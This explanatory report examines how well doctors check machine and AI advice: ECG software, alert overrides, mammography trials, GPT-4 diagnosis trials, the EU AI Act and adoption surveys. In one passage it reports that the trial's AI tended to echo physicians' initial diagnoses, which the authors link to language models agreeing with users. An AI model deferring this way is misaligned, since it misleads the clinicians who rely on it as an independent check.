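Missed errors fall from 1.0% of readings to 0.4%, so patients are better off even though the doctor's checking has become much worse. Any software with an error rate below 1% would lead to fewer missed errors than the old arrangement, even if nobody checked it. But weaker checking still lets through 30 extra errors that careful checking would have caught. The doctor is complacent if catching those 30 would have been worth the time.

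The benefit can disappear if the software gets worse. In the last row, the error rate returns to 5% and the doctor still catches only 20% of errors, so 400 get through, four times as many as with the old software. An error rate of 1.25% would be enough to bring missed errors back to the old level of 1% of readings.

The error rate could rise because the manufacturer changes the software or the hospital starts treating different patients. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, tested one ECG program on 526 patients and found that it misread about 39% of the tracings. The rate was 31.7% for patients under 60 and 46.4% for those 60 or over. If the share of patients aged 60 or over at a clinic rose from 20% to 80%, these figures imply that the program's error rate would rise from about 35% to 43%, with no change to the software. The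 rates are so high partly because the researchers counted many kinds of discrepancy, including some that would rarely affect treatment.

The doctor in the example would eventually get a hint that something had changed. If she signs 20 readings a day, she used to catch an error about once every 50 working days, and now she catches one about every five. But she misses four errors for each one she catches. If her detection rate fell because she has lost the skill of reading ECGs, becoming suspicious will not restore that skill.

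### What 300 correct readings prove

People usually learn how reliable a machine is from its record, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a machine's error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives a convenient approximation that statisticians call the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

After a doctor has seen 300 correct readings in a row, the machine's error rate could still be about 1%, because a machine that is wrong 1% of the time would produce such a run about one time in 20. To conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, the doctor would need to see about 3,000 correct readings in a row.

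The rule also assumes that she would have noticed any error. If she notices only one in five, then 300 readings without a noticed error are compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. To her, this record looks the same as one in which she checked every tracing carefully and found no errors. Weak checking can increase her trust in the machine because she misses errors that would have reduced it.

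A good record on common cases is also weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose three of the 300 patients were having a heart attack and the software recognised all three. By the same 5% standard, it could still miss up to 63% of heart attacks.

### When other work needs attention

People can also stop checking without deciding to. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of this. Forty people flew a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system looked for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

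After about 20 minutes of monitoring a system while also steering and managing fuel, participants were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it kept changing. Other participants, who only had to monitor, noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. It is less clear from this experiment whether people check a more reliable machine less, because it mainly compared constant with changing reliability, rather than high with low.

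Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This describes an emergency doctor's work better than that of a cardiologist who is only over-reading a batch of ECGs.

But even a person with only one task may struggle to keep checking a reliable machine. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators of power stations, factories and aircraft will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. She drew on experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Managers often tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log,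 but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A doctor's signature under a computer reading may likewise be poor evidence that she looked at the tracing.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asking a person to check those decisions. She called the checking "an impossible task". She based her argument on other people's studies, mostly of industry, and this part of it is too strong for much of medicine. A doctor can doubt the software's result without repeating its calculation, by comparing the reading with the patient's symptoms, an older ECG or a blood test.

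The argument applies better to software that finds things no doctor can see. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) mentions newer programs that can find signs of atrial fibrillation in an ECG taken while the heart is beating normally. A cardiologist looking at the same tracing will see a normal rhythm, which neither confirms nor refutes the result.

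### Looking for something rare

A more reliable machine also makes its remaining errors harder to find, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which people searched images of baggage for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled.

Radiologists appear to have the same difficulty. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of mammograms. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer,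 and missed only 12%.

The 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But the later session differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, though people may also try harder when they know researchers are scoring them. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

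People seem much more likely to miss a target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, found that detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency. Players responded to how often each kind of item appeared, so a doctor might be good at spotting a common software error, such as a false report of a heart attack, and still miss one that she sees once a year.

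These results suggest that a fall in detection from 80% to 20%, as in the example above, is possible but pessimistic for an error rate of 0.5%. However, they come from people searching for cancers and forbidden objects, not for a machine's mistakes.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people become less willing to say "yes" when they are unsure. This is often sensible, and Evans and colleagues compare it to doubting that a light in the sky is a flying saucer. In their study, the false alarm rate was 27% when targets were common and 20% in the clinic, where they were rare. This fits the explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

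People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the computer asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two groups. If this also holds for doctors, telling them to be more suspicious of the software may achieve little, because they are thinking about something else. But searching for letters on a home computer is duller than reading ECGs, and a doctor has more reason to concentrate.

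### Thirteen years of ECG reports

Few studies follow the same users for the months or years needed to observe a decline in checking. Parasuraman and colleagues' sessions totaled two hours. Evans and colleagues spread their cases over nine months but did not measure whether radiologists became less careful during that time. Outside medicine, usage logs from AI agents are starting to provide longer records.

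Chiu and colleagues studied a much longer period, comparing the software's preliminary report with the physician's final version for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, from 2011 to 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports overall, but the share fell unevenly over time. The table also shows how many of the reports came from the two newest versions of the software.

| Period | Reports that physicians changed | From version 22 | From version 23 |
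|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019–20 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

A physician who studies a tracing and agrees with the software leaves the report unchanged, as does one who signs without looking, so fewer corrections do not show that over-reading had become less careful. Chiu and colleagues suggest that physicians had less to correct because the software had improved.

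Better software can't easily explain the largest drop, between 2017–18 and 2019–20, because version 22 produced most of the reports in both periods. Even if physicians had changed none of the version 23 reports in 2019–20, they would have changed only about 25% of the others, compared with 39.4% two years earlier. Something else must have contributed. Physicians may have checked less carefully, but staff turnover could also have lowered the rate. Eight of the 104 physicians together read more than half of the ECGs in the sample, so if one or two meticulous readers left, the rate could fall sharply without anyone changing their habits. Chiu and colleagues could not account for turnover.

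The study also can't show whether physicians began reviewing the software's readings less often, because it left out every ECG that no physician had reviewed. So the evidence that cardiologists check ECG software less than they used to is suggestive at best.

Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%, so doctors don't simply become more critical with experience. The least experienced doctors may trust the software more or feel less able to overrule it.

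Over-reading still had a purpose. When the software reported an "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart from a heart attack), physicians deleted the phrase 44.6% of the time. If the physicians were mostly right, a hospital that stopped over-reading would leave many patients with a record of a heart attack they never had.

### How hospitals reduce checking

Hospitals can also reduce checking by changing who does it and how much time they have, even if doctors stay as careful as before. For example, they can use software to choose which cases an expert sees. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* describes a screening study in which 2,141 people recorded 162,515 ECGs. The software found nothing abnormal for 603 people, and a nurse decided that another 1,348 had no signs of possible atrial fibrillation. Cardiologists reviewed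 ECGs from only the remaining 190 people, about 9% of the total.

This was a reasonable use of cardiologists' time, since spending one minute on every ECG would have taken them about 2,700 hours. But they saw only the cases that the software and the nurse passed on, so even a highly skilled cardiologist could not correct the software if it wrongly cleared one of the 603.

People who are less able to check machine readings also use them. According to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, users now include paramedical staff and doctors in other fields as well as cardiologists, for instance in health checks and before operations. The software benefits patients by making ECGs possible in places without a cardiologist, but its errors are also most likely to go uncorrected there.

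If software saves time, managers may give each doctor more cases. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who work twice as fast make 25% more omission errors. A radiologist who used to miss 20% of abnormalities would miss 25%. By this estimate, a heavier workload alone would not come close to cutting detection from 80% to 20%, and some hospitals might accept the extra errors to examine twice as many patients. But the workload can also grow a little each year, and the article reports that some radiologists are interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes.

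Removing a second reader could do more damage. If two readers each catch 80% of errors independently, 4% get past both, compared with 20% for a single reader. The real difference is smaller, because readers tend to find the same cases hard and may each count on the other. Hospitals do not always remove the second reader when a machine makes it possible. Britain, for example, decided to keep two human readers for mammograms.

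Decisions like these are harder to reverse than an individual's habits. A doctor who catches a bad error can look more closely the next day, but a hospital that has cut its over-reading staff may need months to hire and train replacements.

### Warnings that clinicians ignore

Prescribing software has the opposite problem, because clinicians reject most of its advice. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous dose or a harmful interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

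Many of these decisions were right. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A warning may concern a risk the doctor already knows about, or a drug the patient has taken safely for years. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore cautions against treating an override as a sign of inattention.

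Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already removed many unimportant warnings, yet clinicians accepted only 40% of the rest. Reviewers judged 158 of 496 sampled overrides (31.8%) inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or harm to the heart. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most warnings, so the share may be lower among others.

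The checking model helps explain this behaviour. If 19 out of 20 warnings don't matter for the patient, reading each one carefully seems as wasteful as checking an ECG that is almost certainly right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alarms can eventually make overriding warnings a habit, so clinicians also dismiss the ones that could prevent harm.

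The evidence for such a habit is mixed. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert about certain painkillers made an override more likely. But many alerts appeared when doctors renewed a prescription for a patient who had already tolerated the drug, which is a good reason to override them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded or because they have grown used to seeing the same one. According to a 2017 summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, overrides were more common when one patient triggered several alerts, but were not related to the clinician's overall workload or repeated exposure to the same alert. Clinicians may ignore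 alerts because too many arrive at once, rather than because years of false alarms have made them less attentive.

A clinician can ignore a machine's warnings and still rely on it too much. A doctor who dismisses nine alerts out of ten may dismiss one about a dangerous prescription, and may also miss a dangerous prescription that triggers no alert, because seeing no alert is reassuring. Participants in the prescribing experiment described earlier apparently felt reassured in this way.

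## Which measures keep human checking effective

Hospitals can try to keep checking effective by changing when doctors see a machine's advice, what comes with it, how they practise and what they learn about their own mistakes. A good test of a measure would give two groups of doctors the same mixture of right and wrong advice, use the measure in only one group, and count both the errors doctors catch and the right advice they reject. Few studies have done all this, so much of the evidence is indirect.

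### Recording one's own judgement first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's has to search the evidence herself. This should stop the machine's answer from narrowing her search, and it makes any disagreement hard to overlook.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with GPT-4, an OpenAI model now well behind newer ones. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and could revise. The researchers had also instructed the AI to summarize where it and the physician disagreed.

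| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

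This result seems to count against having physicians record their own judgement first. But the AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the advice is wrong.

Recording a first answer also makes it possible to see how the advice changed it. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians read the AI's opinion and fell in 12. The other group had no earlier answers to compare, so the same count can't be made for them. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could be due to chance.

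The trial also found that the AI was more likely to repeat a physician's diagnoses if it saw them first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% when it had not. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not always prevent this. Everett and colleagues link the effect to language models' tendency to agree with their users. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is a poor check on them, so a hospital would do better to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

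### Physicians with AI and AI alone

Everett and colleagues designed their system after a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. In that trial, access to GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot hardly raised physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the physicians' adjusted gain, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians may have written poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

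The later trial used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone did about equally well in both, so Everett and colleagues credit the physicians' better results to the design of their system. They may be right, but the physicians' greater experience with AI could explain part of the improvement. In the earlier trial, 32% of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial also had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

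Goh and colleagues published another trial in 2025, on managing patients' care. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

The gap was much wider in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which scored 250 physicians' treatment plans from 0 to 100 on how fully the plans met requirements that specialists had set for each case. The average was 53 without AI and 66 with it, but the AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Employees of the developer took part in the research, and the score measures the plans' content, not patient outcomes. A meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), also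 found that people with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

According to epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues concluded from such results, in JAMA in August 2026, that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians working with it. They called this prospect "unsettling" but probable. Average scores cannot settle the question, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. But a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to stop dangerous mistakes needs evidence that doctors do stop them, and these trials did not measure that.

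Evidence from ordinary clinics is only beginning to appear. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

### Explanations and training

Explanations are supposed to let doctors notice a machine's errors, such as a pneumonia diagnosis based on the wrong part of an X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a randomised study with written cases. Bokov and colleagues report that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Also in 2023, Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though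 the explanations contained errors.

More recent work does not support the idea either. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often accepted wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

The review also suggests why some advice is easier to check. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, and looking takes seconds. To check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, a doctor has to do much of the reasoning the machine was supposed to spare them. This would explain why AI has helped more with finding cancers and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this explanation directly.

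Another approach is to train doctors rather than change the display. The Pakistani trial showed that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course on AI, but it did not show whether the course helped. Courses on how language models fail may also be too narrow, because doctors may have trouble rejecting bad advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a human expert.

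### Planted errors

A hospital could insert a wrong reading now and then, record whether the doctor catches it, and withdraw it before it affects a patient. Planted errors would make mistakes more common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study noticed more failures when the machine's reliability varied. Neither finding shows that planted errors would keep doctors alert for months.

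Planted errors would at least measure how well doctors check. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 ECGs a week and the software misreads 0.5% of them. She meets a real error about once a fortnight, and if she misses it, nobody may find out. If the hospital plants one error a week, it has 20 tests with known answers after 20 weeks. If she catches 16, her true detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%. If she catches four, it is probably between 6% and 44%. Twenty tests are enough to distinguish a careful checker from one who has stopped looking, but not to detect a small decline.

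Planted errors may teach a doctor to distrust good software. If she used to change 1% of the software's correct readings and now changes 2%, she adds about 10 errors per 1,000 readings, twice as many as the software makes. The hospital should therefore also count the correct readings she changes.

### Regular work without the machine

Working unaided is meant to preserve the skill and the habit of searching. The airline pilots who had flown by hand most recently were the most precise, which supports this. But the Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If exposure to AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

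Switching the AI off for some patients also means worse care for them if the AI helps. If AI raised adenoma detection from 28.4% to 34%, switching it off for every tenth patient would mean about six fewer detections per 1,000 patients. Radiologists could avoid this by practising on stored images, but colonoscopists could not practise handling the camera that way.

### Forms and feedback

A structured form makes the doctor collect the relevant findings whether or not the machine prompts for them. In Adams and colleagues' study of abdominal pain, the form alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in diagnosis.

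Doctors learn from audit with feedback about mistakes they would otherwise never discover. Those who received it in the same study did even better. In Leeds, though, the gain disappeared when the feedback stopped, so a single round of audit is probably not enough. These studies measured how well doctors diagnosed patients. Better diagnosticians should also catch more of a computer's mistakes, but the studies did not test this.

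A hospital can also audit the machine, which is sometimes the only measure that works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. By comparing alerts with patients' outcomes, a hospital can discover failures that a doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice.

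The review proposes two further audits as ideas for research. One would measure how often doctors override the software, and the other how well they perform without it. As with the ECG corrections in Los Angeles, a low override rate does not necessarily mean that doctors are checking carelessly.

### Giving some cases a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence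 model*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
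| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that only about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group had a second reader. The programme still found more cancers, without more false alarms.

The trial found 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is therefore less certain than the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* suggests. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly did so, since the confidence interval allows for an increase of up to 18%.

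Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI does not show that radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. In the Norwegian data behind *Performance across different versions*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for more than half of those interval cancers.

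*Augmentation or erosion?*, a small study, suggests that working with an AI may make readers worse at catching the cancers it misses. Ten British mammogram readers found a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% when working with the AI. In the MASAI trial, the AI apparently helped readers find enough other cancers to outweigh any such losses. But the trial both changed the number of readers and showed them the AI's marks, so it can't separate the effects of those two changes.

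*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings, but having two radiologists read every mammogram gives up the main saving in MASAI.

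### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence supports a benefit, which is not the same as how well they might work.

| Measure | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A second reader only for high-risk cases | A randomised trial with 105,934 women found more cancers with less reading |
| 2. Structured forms | Diagnosis improved in a large study in eight hospitals, without random assignment |
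| 3. Audit with feedback | Diagnosis improved in the same study and in Leeds, where the gain did not last |
| 4. Recording one's own judgement first | A randomised trial with 70 physicians found no clear advantage, but did not plant wrong advice |
| 5. Planted errors | Indirect evidence that people miss fewer targets when targets are common |
| 6. Regular work without the machine | Indirect and conflicting evidence from pilots and colonoscopists |
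| 7. Training about AI | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group |
| 8. Explanations | They did not remove the harm from biased advice and can make wrong answers more persuasive |

Explanations rank last because researchers have tested them with wrong advice and got poor results. Planted errors could be much more effective than their rank suggests.

Hospitals and manufacturers already use several measures without support from these trials. They offer staff courses on AI and display explanations beside its output. In two older measures, radiologists read a mammogram before seeing the software's marks, and doctors review the computer's interpretation of ECGs.

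### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, known as automation bias.

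Awareness of automation bias offers limited protection, since the trained Pakistani physicians still followed wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on manufacturers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a manufacturer can print a warning, but the hospital decides how many ECGs a doctor must sign in an hour.

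The Act's rules on training are weak too. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The same amendment postponed its start date for them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) also reports. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the article's requirements where other product law protects people equally well. According to Osborne Clarke, a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and move medical devices to a part of the Act under which the AI rules apply to them only to a limited extent.

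Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore give false assurance that a flawed algorithm is safe, and they let its makers and buyers shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green would instead require an institution to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

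Hospitals using the sepsis program could have followed a rule that a doctor must review every alert, but the rule would not have covered the two thirds of cases the program missed, because those cases produced no alert.

Supporters of Article 14 reply that removing the oversight duty would be worse. Stephen Gilbert, a specialist in medical device regulation, told Medical Device Network that the article's oversight requirements are "completely needed" for medical devices. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper against an earlier attempt to move medical devices out of the main rules, warned that the move would leave the devices labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful obligations. A doctor who notices a mistake also needs the power to overrule the machine, which Article 14 would guarantee.

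Green's claim that people are unable to check machines effectively is also too strong for medicine. In the Swedish ECG records, physicians corrected more than half of the software's false reports of irregular rhythms. But they left the rest uncorrected, so a rule that only requires a physician to review each reading would give false assurance. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and regulators could cite that word to demand evidence of how many errors typical users catch in working conditions. Such evidence would meet part of Green's objection, but regulators may accept a warning in the manual instead.

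## What the medical record predicts for oversight of AI advisors

Doctors have started using AI before rules on oversight are in place. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 74% of US doctors used generative AI at work at least once a week in March 2026, up from 38% in 2025. The share who used it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%, and the share who never used it fell from 43% to 9%. These figures are rough because the polling firm Ipsos questioned only 203 doctors from online panels. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest, since it sells reference tools to clinicians.

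The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which had 1,692 respondents, found a slower rise. In early 2026, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure is 81%, probably the source of the "more than 80%" that the AAMC reported, but it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

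The most common use of AI was summarising research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians did. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

The table compares these rises with earlier machines by showing how fast the odds of use grew each year.

| Technology | What researchers counted | Change | Yearly growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays for fractures, one hospital | Patients | 8.7% to 50%, 1900–1909 | 30% |
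| Computer-aided detection (CAD) | Mammograms | 3.6% to 60.5%, 2001–2006 | 110% |
| AI for any task (AMA) | Physicians | 38% to 72%, 2023–2026 | 60% or more |
| AI for diagnosis (AMA) | Physicians | 12% to 17%, 2024–2026 | 20% or more |
| AI at least weekly (Wolters Kluwer) | Doctors | 38% to 74%, 2025–2026 | 360% |

AI in general has spread faster among doctors than X-rays did, and possibly faster than CAD. But AI for diagnosis may be spreading no faster than X-rays for fractures did after 1900. The comparison is loose because the AI figures count doctors and the older ones count cases. The AMA added two tasks to its list in 2026, which may have raised the total slightly.

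### Whose skills doctors worry about

The finding that 77% of physicians worry about losing skills also comes from the Wolters Kluwer survey. Lenharo, whose article made the figure widely known, wrote that they were worried about losing "their skills", but the survey asked how concerned doctors were about "deskilling" without specifying whose skills.

When the AMA surveyed physicians about different groups separately, 70% were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, 40% were concerned about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Many of the 77% were therefore probably thinking of other people. Rachael Bedard, a physician, draws the same contrast between herself and trainees in *AI made me a better doctor* (2026), an article in The Straits Times.

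Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%). These figures measure worry rather than skill, so experienced doctors may be right that trainees have more to lose, but they may also overrate themselves.

### How well AI now diagnoses

Microsoft has built a system that simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step. It diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*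 (2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because a generalist would often refer a complex case to a specialist.

The gap was smaller on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that used cases from a Boston emergency department. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the AI was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. Newer models have since overtaken the one tested, OpenAI's o1-preview.

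### Five predictions

The medical record suggests five predictions for hospitals' first five years of using an AI advisor on most eligible cases. The percentages are judgements of how likely each prediction is to come true, not calculations.

| Prediction | Basis in medicine | Measurable sign | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a hospital displays advice affects its use more than accuracy does | Doctors accepted ECG readings that printed automatically and gave up the Leeds program, which they had to consult | Doctors use a weaker tool that shows its answer automatically in more cases than a stronger one they must open | 85% |
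| Doctors spend less time reviewing each case | Most checks find no error, and hospitals want to save time | The median time between opening the AI's output and signing falls for cases of similar difficulty | 75% |
| Unaided skill falls first among trainees | Trainees never learned heart sounds well, while most evidence on experienced colonoscopists shows no lasting loss | New trainees score lower without AI than earlier ones did at the same stage, while experienced doctors' scores hold steady | 65% |
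| Formal sign-off outlasts real checking | Swedish physicians reviewed ECG readings but left many errors uncorrected | Doctors still sign nearly every case but catch fewer planted errors | 75% |
| Missed errors cluster after a change in patients or software | The Leeds program became less accurate in other hospitals | More errors per 1,000 cases reach patients in the three months after a change than in the three months before | 60% |

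The prediction about display deserves the most confidence because the pattern held for several machines over several decades. Doctors would probably dispute it. In the AMA survey, 88% said validation of a tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important to them in adopting it. But radiologists adopted CAD before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. A hospital could test the prediction by showing the AI's answer automatically on a randomly chosen half of its wards.

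No long-term study has measured review time, so the second prediction is based mainly on incentives. It could be wrong if AI advisors write long answers that take time to read. In one of the trials by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 took longer than those without it. Shorter reviews would not by themselves prove complacency.

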